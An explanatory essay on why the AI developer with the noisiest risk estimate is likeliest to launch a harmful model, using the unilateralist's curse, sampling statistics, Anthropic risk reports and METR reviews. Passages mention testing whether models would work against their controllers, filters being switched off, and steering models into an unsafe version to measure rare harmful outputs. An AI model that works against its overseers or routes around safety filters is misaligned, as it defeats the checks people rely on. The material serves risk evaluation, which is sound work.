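# Why the noisiest AI developers are likeliest to hold the most optimistic risk estimate

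## What makes one developer's risk estimate noisier than another's?

Before releasing a powerful new model, an AI developer normally estimates how much harm the release could do. These estimates contain random error, and some developers' estimates contain far more than others'. When several developers assess the same kind of launch, the lowest risk estimate therefore tends to come from a developer with a large error, even if they are all honest and careful.

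This matters more because developers mostly make release decisions separately. A company can release a model without its rivals' consent, so one reassuring estimate may be enough to get a dangerous capability released, whatever the other companies concluded.

### What goes into a risk estimate

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows some of what can make a developer's risk estimate noisy. In it, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning the model scored so close to the top that the tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff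 judgment, surveying 16 employees on whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. It also assumed that AI research would serve as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, so a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't yet automate those fields either. METR thought this assumption was likely correct but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of outside evidence, including its own test results and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence.

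Tests and staff opinions are both samples, and estimates based on small samples vary more. If a single test result is typically off by s, the average of n independent results is typically off by s/√n. Running sixteen times as many tests therefore cuts the random error to a quarter.

The same arithmetic applies to surveys of people. Five of Anthropic's 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest-risk answer. If those 16 were a random draw from a large staff, that 31% share would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and surveying 160 people would reduce it to below 4. METR considered the small sample a minor issue. It worried more about the answer options, the lowest of which covered every probability from zero to 50%. A company still has to judge where in that range the true probability lies, and two careful companies could easily judge differently.

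Averaging estimates helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes. Colleagues who have read the same memos and used the same model in the same way will share some errors, which asking more of them won't remove. This is one reason to bring in outsiders, though how much they add depends on what the company lets them see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR, which also produced that review, had extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version still had several plausible interpretations.

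Two informed assessors can read related evidence and reach different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

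Developers also use judgment in the last step, when they turn their evidence into a rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its August rating for misalignment, the danger that models act on aims their makers did not intend, to reflect uncertainty. The company added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Someone else at Anthropic might have left the rating unchanged given the same evidence.

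Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether a more capable model would work against the people meant to control it, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. Part of the difficulty is that AI developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to count, whereas car makers can count past crashes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that data on tail risks, meaning small chances of extremely large harm, are scarce, so conclusions depend heavily on the theoretical model an assessor adopts, and different actors end up with very different views. He gave future AI as an example.

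### Noise, bias and prior

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 20% of all harmful requests, and two developers each test a copy of it. One tries 25 requests and the other tries 400.

The first developer should expect five dangerous answers but could easily get three or seven, and so report a rate of 12% or 28%. Its result has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the second developer's. This scatter is **noise**, random error that is as likely to make an estimate too high as too low.

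Now suppose that both developers write their requests only in English, and that the model gives dangerous help less often in English, only 12% of the time. Both will tend to report too low a rate. Testing more English requests brings their estimates closer to 12%, rather than to the model's higher overall rate. This kind of error, which pushes an estimate in one direction on average, is called **bias**.

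Finally, both developers had some expectation, called a **prior**, before they ran any tests. Perhaps earlier models of this type gave dangerous help about 25% of the time. A developer that then finds a rate of 12% in a test of 25 requests has to decide how much weight to give that result relative to its prior.

Noise, bias and priors are harder to separate in practice, but Anthropic's documents contain examples of each. The survey of 16 people was noisy because it was small. It may also have been biased towards low risk, since Anthropic told employees in the title and introduction that it would help rule a capability level in or out, and described the abilities in the key table as ones "that we don't expect to see". The company then asked the respondents whose answers implied higher risk to clarify them. METR had no reason to think that these follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though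 it had seen only summaries of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses a prior when it argues, partly from experience with the company's earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also makes a separate argument from its assessment of the new models.

### Notation

Let V* be the true net value of a launch to everyone, benefits minus harms. A harmful launch has a negative V*. Developers don't know V*, so each has an estimate, x, which equals V* plus an error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are normally distributed (bell-shaped), about two thirds of estimates fall within one σ of V*.

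The unit for V* is the noise of a well-informed developer. The harm from a launch with V* = −1 is therefore about the size of that developer's typical error, so the launch is easy to misjudge.

The most optimistic developer is the one with the highest x. If all the developers agree about the benefits, it also has the lowest estimate of risk. Suppose three developers are considering a launch with V* = −1, and their estimates are −1.7, −0.8 and +0.3. The third is the most optimistic, with an error of +1.3, and is the only one that believes the launch would do more good than harm.

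Whether a developer launches depends on its decision rule. Under the naive rule, a developer launches whenever its own x is above zero, without correcting for noise, so the third developer launches.

### The equal-noise model

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this situation in general form, covering any step that each of several actors could take alone and that would affect all of them. One of its historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who was optimistic enough to do it, and the rabbits devastated large areas of farmland.

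The model has N actors. Each forms an estimate x = V* + error, with errors drawn independently from the same distribution. All actors follow the naive rule, and the value of the step does not depend on who takes it.

Take a harmful step, so that V* is below zero. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if its error is large enough to lift x above zero, that is, if the error exceeds −V*. Call the probability of this p. For normal errors with σ = 1 and V* = −1, p is the chance that a normal variable lands more than one standard deviation above its mean, which is about 16%. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

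P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With V* = −1 and σ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Number of actors | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Any one actor decides correctly about five times in six. If four such actors decide separately, the chance that at least one wrongly launches is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. As the number of actors grows, this chance approaches 100%, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make a harmful step look good. Bostrom and colleagues named this excess of harmful steps the unilateralist's curse.

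The chance that a harmful step goes ahead also depends on how harmful it is. With five actors, a step with V* = −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time and one with V* = −2 about 11% of the time, so the curse is mostly a problem with moderately bad ideas. Beneficial steps are rarely lost, because all five actors would have to underestimate the same step badly.

Every actor in the model wants what is best for everyone, and they differ only in their estimates of what that is. These estimates are unbiased, meaning that errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that an optimism bias would make mistaken launches even more frequent, but they treat that as a separate problem. A pessimism bias could offset the curse for a while, but the risk still grows with the number of actors as long as large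 errors remain possible.

Under the naive rule, a launch happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, regardless of the average. When actors err independently and without bias, the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate gets further from it. With σ = 1, the highest x lies on average about 1.2 above V* among five actors and about 1.5 above it among ten.

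The winner's curse is the counterpart in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) illustrates it with oil companies bidding for the same tract of land. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner tends to have overestimated the amount of oil. The winning bidder bears its own loss, whereas a mistaken launch in Bostrom and colleagues' model harms everyone.

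The model is deliberately simple. The 2013 version concedes that real actors are likely to have different priors and to draw on overlapping information. They may also be less naive, since a fully rational actor would allow for the chance that its own estimate is the highest. And some launches are reversible, which makes the curse milder, though developers still waste effort undoing mistakes and may cause some damage before anyone notices them.

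It also gives every actor the same σ. Raising that shared σ can represent a subject on which everybody is poorly informed, as Armstrong suggests is the case for tail risks. If all five actors have σ = 2 and V* is still −1, the chance of a harmful launch rises from 58% to 84%. But each of the five is still equally likely to be the most optimistic, so the equal-noise model can't identify which type of developer is likeliest to make the mistake. Actual developers differ in how much they test and how many people check the results. In the earlier example, the developer with 25 test requests had four times the noise of the one with 400. From here on, the model gives developers different values of σ, which makes the noisier ones likelier to hold the highest estimate.

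## How often is the noisiest developer the most optimistic?

Suppose N developers estimate the value of the same launch. One has noise σ, and the other N − 1 are well informed, with noise 1. Their errors are independent, normal and unbiased. The noisy developer is the most optimistic whenever its error is the highest. The launch's true value, V*, doesn't affect the ranking because it is part of every estimate.

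### The chance of ranking highest

The noisy developer's error is σZ, where Z is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one. Let Φ(z) be the probability that such a variable is below z. For a given Z, each well-informed developer's error is below σZ with probability Φ(σZ). These errors are independent, so all N − 1 of them are below σZ with probability Φ(σZ)^(N−1).

Take five developers and σ = 3. If the noisy developer draws Z = +0.5, its error is +1.5. Each rival's error is lower than that with probability 93%, so the noisy developer ranks highest 76% of the time. If it draws Z = −0.5, its error is −1.5 and it has almost no chance of ranking highest. Averaging over every possible draw gives its overall chance:

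P(noisy developer ranks highest) = E[Φ(σZ)^(N−1)],

where E stands for the average over Z. For five developers and σ = 3 this comes to 37%. If all five had equal noise, each would have a 20% chance.

With only two developers, the noisier one has the higher estimate exactly half the time, however noisy it is. Each draw of Z is as likely as its opposite, and Φ(σZ) and Φ(−σZ) add up to one, so Φ(σZ) averages 1/2.

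Adding a third developer changes this. Suppose σ is so large that the noisy developer beats any given rival 99% of the time after a lucky draw and 1% of the time after an unlucky one. Against one rival, it still wins half the time. Against two, it beats both 98% of the time when it is lucky and 0.01% of the time when it isn't, which averages 49%. A developer with no noise always estimates V*, so each rival independently has a 50% chance of coming in below it, and it beats both only 25% of the time. Large errors raise a developer's chance of coming first because a single very lucky draw beats all the rivals at once.

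For three developers the average has an exact form. The noisy developer's leads over its two rivals both contain its own error, and so have a correlation of σ²/(1 + σ²). The chance that two normal variables with that correlation are both positive is

1/4 + arcsin(σ²/(1 + σ²))/2π.

At σ = 1 this gives one third, as it should. At σ = 3 it gives 43%. Larger groups need numerical integration:

| Number of developers | Equal noise (σ = 1) | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
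|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 43% | 48% |
| 5 | 20% | 31% | 37% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 31% | 44% |

The noisy developer's chance of being the most optimistic falls as the group grows, but much more slowly than an equal share does. At σ = 3, its chance is about 1.3 times an equal share among three developers, about three times among ten, and about 20 times among a hundred (20% against 1%).

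An observer can't identify the noisy developer just by finding the most optimistic one. In the group of five, the noisy developer is the most optimistic 37% of the time, compared with 16% for each of the well-informed developers. But because there are four well-informed developers, one of them is the most optimistic 63% of the time.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, found the same pattern in competition between organisations. He simulated how often one organisation, whose performance had its own mean and variance, came first against N rivals with identical normal distributions. Against a single rival, a higher mean always improved its chances of coming first, and the variance made no difference. Against two or more, higher variance also improved its chances, and the effect grew with the number of rivals. A large enough increase in variance could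 offset a lower mean.

The same trade-off applies to risk estimates. In a group of five, a developer with σ = 3 could overestimate risk by about one and a half units on average and still be the most optimistic one time in five. So a poorly informed developer with a cautious culture can still have the most optimistic estimate on a particular launch.

### Why one developer cannot exceed one half

To be the most optimistic, the noisy developer must be more optimistic than a given well-informed rival. If both have symmetric errors, this happens exactly half the time. The noisy developer's chance of being the most optimistic in the group therefore can't exceed 1/2, however noisy it is and however large the group. The errors don't have to be normal, but if they are skewed, the chance can exceed 1/2.

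Several noisy developers can exceed it together. Suppose k of them have errors so large that each lands far above or far below all the well-informed estimates, with equal probability. A well-informed developer then ranks highest only if all k land below, which has probability 2^(−k). The chance that one of the noisy developers ranks highest is

1 − 2^(−k),

or 75% for two of them and about 88% for three. With less extreme noise the chance is lower. If two developers out of five have σ = 3, one of the two is the most optimistic 62% of the time, against an equal share of 40%.

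By symmetry, the noisy developer is just as likely to hold the most pessimistic estimate. At σ = 3 in a group of five, it holds the most optimistic estimate 37% of the time, the most pessimistic 37% of the time and one of the three in between 26% of the time. A developer that was the most worried about one launch may therefore be the least worried about the next, even if its staff and methods haven't changed.

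The most optimistic estimate matters most when any developer can launch alone, and the most pessimistic when any developer can block a launch alone. Bostrom and colleagues note that their model also covers the second case, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If each developer could veto launches, the noisy one would be the most likely to block a good launch. In practice, developers can launch but can't block each other's launches, so the noisy developer's errors matter mostly when they are optimistic.

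### Small schools and small counties

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes an analysis by Wainer and Harris Zwerling of fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, in which small schools were overrepresented at both the top and the bottom. The smallest 3% of schools included six of the 50 highest-scoring schools, four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference, and nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. A small school's average varies more because it depends on fewer pupils.

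Many supporters of small schools looked only at the top of such lists. According to Wainer, foundations and school districts then spent heavily on splitting large schools into smaller ones, before the Gates Foundation moved away from the policy in 2005. In the eleventh-grade results, pupils at larger schools did better on average, but small schools were still over-represented among both the best and the worst. This is an example of March's trade-off in real data, because greater variance put some small schools at the top despite their lower average as a group.

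Gelman (2005) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok on a similar case in North Carolina, which paid awards to the schools whose grades rose most. Schools in the smallest tenth placed in the state's top 25 about 27% of the time, compared with about 1% for schools in the largest tenth. The worst results also came from the smallest tenth.

Disease rates follow the same pattern. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are those with the highest. Wainer notes that a single death is enough to move a county of 100 people from one extreme to the other.

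Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out how strong this effect is when an area's sample size has nothing to do with its true level. Let the true levels vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, let single measurements vary with standard deviation s, and let a county have n measurements. Its observed average then exceeds a cut-off c with probability

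Φ((μ − c)/√(τ² + s²/n)).

The values s = 1 and τ = 0.7 come from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes in 274 counties. Some counties had one measured home, and one had 261. The cut-off was meant to catch the highest tenth of counties. A county with a single measurement has a 20% chance of exceeding it, while the county with 261 has a 7% chance. Shrinkage reverses the pattern, making well-sampled counties the most likely to appear at the top.

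Schools and counties have different true values, so their rankings reflect real differences as well as noise, whereas the developers in the model are all estimating the same V*, so their ranking reflects only error. In practice, each company assesses its own AI model, and some are safer than others, which would weaken the effect.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulates an evaluator comparing 30 charitable projects whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 of the projects and 200 lives for the other 15. The two groups are equally good on average, yet in ten thousand runs the project with the highest estimate came from the noisier group 93% of the time.

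The noisy group's errors are four times as large as the others', but its estimates are only twice as spread out because real differences between projects add to the spread of both groups. The figure still reaches 93% because there are 15 noisy projects, and the limit for 15 is almost 100%. An evaluator who ignored the noisy projects and chose the highest estimate among the others would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall. titotal adds that errors common to several projects would weaken the effect.

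### From the highest estimate to a launch

An overestimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes this distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. Such a company may overestimate its winner and still have picked the right version. It will be disappointed, but no other version would have done better.

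Likewise, a developer that overestimates V* by two units does no harm if the launch was worth making anyway. It also does no harm if V* is −5, because it estimates −3 and still holds back.

Under the naive rule, a developer with noise σ makes a harmful launch with probability Φ(V*/σ). This depends only on the ratio of V* to σ, so a developer with σ = 3 is as likely to launch at V* = −3 as a well-informed one with σ = 1 is at V* = −1, about 16% in both cases. The group's chance of a harmful launch is still one minus the chance that everyone holds back, but the chance that everyone holds back is now a product of unequal probabilities.

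When V* = −2, replacing one of five well-informed developers with a noisy one (σ = 3) raises the chance of a wrong launch from 11% to 32%. A well-informed developer holds back 97.7% of the time and the noisy one 74.8%, so the probability that all five hold back falls from 0.977^5, or 89%, to 0.977^4 × 0.748, or 68%.

| True value of the launch | Wrong launch, five at σ = 1 | Wrong launch, four at σ = 1 and one at σ = 3 | Share of the mixed group's wrong launches in which the noisy developer is the most optimistic |
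|---|---|---|---|
| V* = −0.5 | 84% | 87% | 41% |
| V* = −1 | 58% | 68% | 49% |
| V* = −2 | 11% | 32% | 78% |
| V* = −3 | 0.7% | 16% | 97% |

The more harmful the launch, the larger the share of the risk that comes from the noisy developer. When V* = −0.5, the noisy developer adds little risk because even well-informed developers often misjudge the launch, and with five of them at least one usually does. When V* = −3, almost all the risk comes from the noisy developer. Well-informed developers very rarely make an error of three units, but for the noisy developer that is an ordinary error of one standard deviation.

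The last column also qualifies the earlier figure of 37%, which is the noisy developer's chance of being the most optimistic when nothing is known about the estimates. Wrong launches happen only when the highest estimate is too high by at least the size of the harm, and in the worst of them the noisy developer is nearly always responsible.

At V* = −1, the one noisy developer adds as much risk as about three extra well-informed developers would. At V* = −2 it adds as much as about 13 would, and at V* = −3 as much as about 128. For the most harmful launches, the number of developers therefore matters much less than whether any of them is poorly informed. A second developer with σ = 3 in the group of five would raise the chance of a wrong launch from 32% to 48% at V* = −2, and from 16% to 30% at V* = −3.

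The expected loss, which is the chance of a wrong launch multiplied by the harm it does, changes too. Among five well-informed developers, it is 0.58 units for a proposed launch with V* = −1, 0.22 at V* = −2 and only 0.02 at V* = −3. These developers make many small mistakes and hardly any big ones. In the mixed group, the losses are 0.68, 0.64 and 0.49. The expected loss from a very harmful launch is now not far below that from a mildly harmful one, although the very harmful launch happens much less often.

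Noise has little effect on good launches. At V* = +1, a well-informed developer goes ahead 84% of the time and the noisy one 63% of the time, but the chance that all five developers hold back is only about 0.01% in the well-informed group and 0.02% in the mixed one.

This applies to capabilities that several developers could release. If the noisy developer were the only one able to release a beneficial capability, its hesitation would also have a downside.

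### More noise at a fixed threshold

The naive rule selects at a fixed threshold, since a developer launches everything it values above zero, however many launches that is. In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) study what happens when the noise in such decisions grows. They compare each decision with the one a perfectly informed person would make. When the two differ, the loss is the distance between the true value and the threshold.

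They prove that this loss never falls as noise increases. Scaling up an error can turn a right decision into a wrong one, but not the reverse. Suppose V* = −2 and the developer's error is +0.8. Its estimate is −1.2, so it rightly holds back. Tripling the error would raise the estimate to +0.4, and the developer would launch. If the original error had been +2.5, the developer would have launched wrongly, and tripling the error would only have raised its estimate from +0.5 to +5.5.

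With normal errors, the share of options that a decision-maker selects approaches one half as noise grows. The probability that a developer goes ahead with a single harmful launch has the same limit. At V* = −2, the developer goes ahead 2% of the time if σ = 1, 25% if σ = 3 and 42% if σ = 10, but never more than half the time, however large σ is.

Lu and Smits also found that noise can raise the average value of the selected options, even as the loss from mistakes grows. If errors are independent and normally distributed, this can happen when more than about 80% of the options are worth selecting. Noise then leads the decision-maker to reject many options that were only slightly worthwhile, which raises the average value of those selected.

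Suppose the values of a developer's possible launches are normally distributed and 95% of them are beneficial. With perfect information, the developer would make all the beneficial launches and no others. If its estimates instead have noise 1.7 times as large as the spread of the true values, it makes only 80% of the possible launches. The average value of the launches it makes is 4% higher than with perfect information, but their total value is about 12% lower, and about 40% of the harmful launches go ahead.

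A developer with poor judgement could therefore have a record of past releases that looks good on average. The average leaves out the beneficial launches that the developer wrongly rejected, and the harmful launches it allowed are too few to lower the average much. The calculation also assumes that harms are normally distributed. A rare, enormously harmful launch would lower the average sharply, but only after it had happened.

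This can't occur when the number of selections is fixed in advance. Lu and Smits show that a decision-maker who must fill a set number of places always does at least as well with less noise, at every standard of quality. AI developers don't usually face such a quota, so the fixed threshold describes their decisions more closely.

### Errors that developers share

So far each developer's error has been independent of the others'. In practice, developers use some of the same tests, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they also make some of the same mistakes. Write an estimate as

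x = V* + S + e,

where S is the error that all the developers share and e is the developer's own error. Adding S to every estimate moves them all up or down together and leaves their order unchanged. Only the e's determine who is the most optimistic.

S matters a great deal to the launch decision, which depends on whether x is above zero. Suppose all five developers rely on an English-only test like the one described earlier, and it makes a launch with V* = −2 look one unit better than it is. They will then treat the launch as they would normally treat one with V* = −1, and the mixed group's chance of a wrong launch will rise from 32% to 68%. A shared error of one unit in the other direction would lower the chance to 16%.

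These two errors don't cancel over many launches. If S is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average chance of a wrong launch at V* = −2 is 42%, compared with 32% without shared error. For five well-informed developers, the figures are 29% and 11%. Adding shared error to each developer's own error makes seriously harmful launches more frequent, even though it doesn't affect who ranks highest.

Shared error lowers the chance of a wrong launch if it replaces individual error. For five developers that each have a total noise of one, and a launch with V* = −1, the chance is 58% if their errors are fully independent and about 41% if half of the variance is shared. If all of it is shared, the developers reach identical estimates and the chance is 16%, the same as for one developer alone. Fully shared error therefore removes the unilateralist's curse, but the group is no better informed than a single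 member.

An experiment on AI test scores shows how much it can matter whether errors are shared or separate. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) examines what happens when someone tests several candidates and reports the best score. That score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the most optimistic developer's risk estimate tends to be too low.

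They first derived how large this bias could possibly be when the candidates' errors are independent but unequal in size. For N candidates it is at most

√((N − 1)/(2N)) × √(sum of the N variances).

For five developers with σ = 1, the limit is 1.4 units, and the actual bias with normal errors is about 1.2. If one of the five has σ = 3, the limit rises to 2.3 and the actual bias to 1.8. Five equally noisy developers with that same total variance would have a bias of about 1.9. So for a fixed total variance, concentrating the noise in one developer hardly changes how high the highest estimate is, and mainly affects which developer holds it.

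Viakhirev and colleagues then measured the bias in practice. Their candidates included eight configurations of one small language model and sets of simpler classifiers. The configurations varied in how they prompted the model and how much randomness they allowed in its answers. Using a fixed number of test questions, the researchers compared giving every candidate the same questions with giving each its own smaller random set. They repeated each comparison 20,000 times.

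Giving every configuration the same questions cut the bias by a median factor of 4.9. In one case, with 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the best score was 19 percentage points too high when each of the eight configurations answered its own eight questions, and 3 points too high when all eight answered all 64.

Part of this improvement comes from each candidate answering eight times as many questions under the shared design, which alone reduces its random error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Most of the rest comes from shared error cancelling out. If the 64 questions happen to be easy, every candidate's score rises, but the differences between candidates hardly change, so none ranks first merely because it had easier questions.

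The bias in this experiment is an average over many random sets of questions, so easy sets and hard sets balance out. A developer deciding on one launch has only one set. If that set is too easy to pass, all the developers that use it will underestimate the risk.

The candidates in the experiment also had nearly equal noise. In each pool, the largest variance for a single question was between 1.15 and 1.81 times the smallest, whereas a developer with σ = 3 has nine times the variance of a well-informed one. So the experiment is good evidence that a common test reduces the bias of the best score, but it doesn't measure how much one very noisy participant would add to that bias.

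Common tests would reduce a noisy developer's disadvantage only where they replace its own weak evidence. If the developer has to run and interpret additional tests itself, the errors from those tests remain in e and still affect the ranking.

Shared error leaves the ranking of developers' estimates unchanged only if everyone gives the shared evidence the same weight. A large developer may combine a public benchmark with months of its own testing, while a small one relies on the benchmark alone. If the benchmark makes a launch look two units better than it is, the small developer's estimate rises by two units. If the large developer gives the benchmark half the weight, its estimate rises by only one. This makes the less informed developer one unit more optimistic, even before counting any error of its own.

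## Does thin testing make estimates noisy or simply too low?

So far we have assumed that the noisy developer is as likely to overestimate risk as to underestimate it, which limits its chance of being the most optimistic to one half. This assumption is reasonable for common failures. If a model gives dangerous help 20% of the time, a developer that tries 25 requests will overestimate that rate about as often as it underestimates it. But when failures are rare, a small set of tests usually gives too low an estimate.

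### When failures are rare

Suppose a model fails dangerously in 1% of uses, and each test independently has a 1% chance of revealing a failure. A developer that runs 50 tests has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of finding no failures. With 300 tests the chance is 5%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%.

If 1,000 developers each ran 50 such tests, about 605 would find no failures and report a rate of zero. About 306 would find one failure and report 2%, and the other 89 would report 4% or more. These reports average 1%, the true rate, so the method is unbiased. But most developers underestimate the rate, and the average is correct only because the rest overestimate it by more.

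If one developer runs 50 tests and four others run 1,000 each, each of the four will average ten failures and usually report a rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. The developer with 50 tests can only report zero, or 2% and above, so its estimate is nearly always the lowest or highest of the five. It is the lowest about 60% of the time and the highest about 39%. Its estimate is about 4.5 times as noisy as the others, but normally distributed errors of that size would make it the lowest only 41% of the time.

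Under the naive rule, this skew leads to many more mistakes. Suppose a launch is worth making only if the failure rate is below 0.5%, and the true rate is 1%, so launching would be harmful. A developer that runs 1,000 tests launches if it finds four failures or fewer, which happens 3% of the time. Among five such developers, the chance that at least one launches is 14%. If one of the five has run only 50 tests, the chance is 65%.

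Whether a developer has run too few tests depends on how rare the failure is. A developer will probably find nothing if it expects fewer than about 0.7 failures, which for a 1% failure rate means 68 tests or fewer. For much rarer failures, even the larger test programmes are too small. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a developer with 1,000 tests finds nothing 90% of the time. In about two thirds of cases all five developers report zero, so their results don't distinguish them. The small developer stands out most when a failure is common enough for its rivals to find but too rare for its own tests to catch.

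### What a clean result leaves open

A developer that finds no failures has still learned something, because a high failure rate would probably have shown up. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004) derives for small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 tests the answer is close to 3/n. This is the **rule of three**: no failures in n tests leaves a rate of up to about 3/n open at 95% confidence.

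| Tests, all passed | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Chance of this if the true rate is 0.1% | Highest rate left open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 6% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.3% |

The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were 6% or more, a developer with 50 tests would find nothing at most about 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 6% also depends on the developer's prior, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

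Upper bounds can reverse the ranking of two developers. A developer that finds no failures in 50 tests has a lower estimate than one that finds ten in 1,000, 0% compared with 1%. But the first can rule out only failure rates above about 6%, while the second can rule out anything above about 1.7%. Some launch rules therefore use upper bounds instead of estimates.

Drug regulators already apply this reasoning. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they require companies to use the rule of three when setting an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that didn't appear in their trials. The review also notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. A small trial gives a high limit even for a harmless drug.

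AI developers more often report error bars, and the usual formula for these fails on clean results. It puts a 95% interval of

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

around an observed failure rate r. The developer with ten failures in 1,000 tests would report 1% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. The developer with none in 50 would report zero plus or minus zero, because r = 0 makes the interval vanish. If the true rate is 1%, a developer with 50 tests will report an interval containing it only 39% of the time, instead of the promised 95%.

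*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on 80,000 simulated sets of test results. The paper used 100 true success rates, spread evenly between zero and 100%, and simulated 200 test sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from three questions to 100. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much smaller than in the example above because few of the simulated rates were close to zero or 100%.

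The same problem appeared in real results from a 20-question benchmark of how well models use software tools, where some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are easy to compute, the Wilson score interval and a simple Bayesian interval. With no failures in 50 tests, both have an upper limit of about 7%. A small developer can therefore report its uncertainty properly with almost no extra effort and without running more tests.

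### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The gap between testing and use is much larger in practice than in these examples. As Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* explains, a company may test a model on thousands of examples, but the model may handle billions of queries a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would almost certainly not appear in the tests but would occur thousands of times a day in use.

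In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small language models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, with the usual randomness in the choice of words, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

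Small samples also ranked the models in the wrong order. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 answers per request, it had responded harmfully to more of the requests. Someone choosing the safer model from a short test would have picked the one with more failures that the test missed.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues developed a more efficient method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times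 fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 ordinary samples would see no failures 95% of the time.

A second approach extrapolates from requests that the model almost always handles safely. If a model refuses two requests, both count as passes, though one might produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand and the other one time in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these probabilities directly. The highest probability among 100 requests is roughly the level that one request in 100 reaches, and the highest among 1,000 is the level that one in 1,000 reaches. On a suitable scale, the highest probability rises in an approximately straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted a line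 to the ten most dangerous requests in a test set and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used only 900 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations they tried, including test sets as small as 100 requests, they did so 72% of the time.

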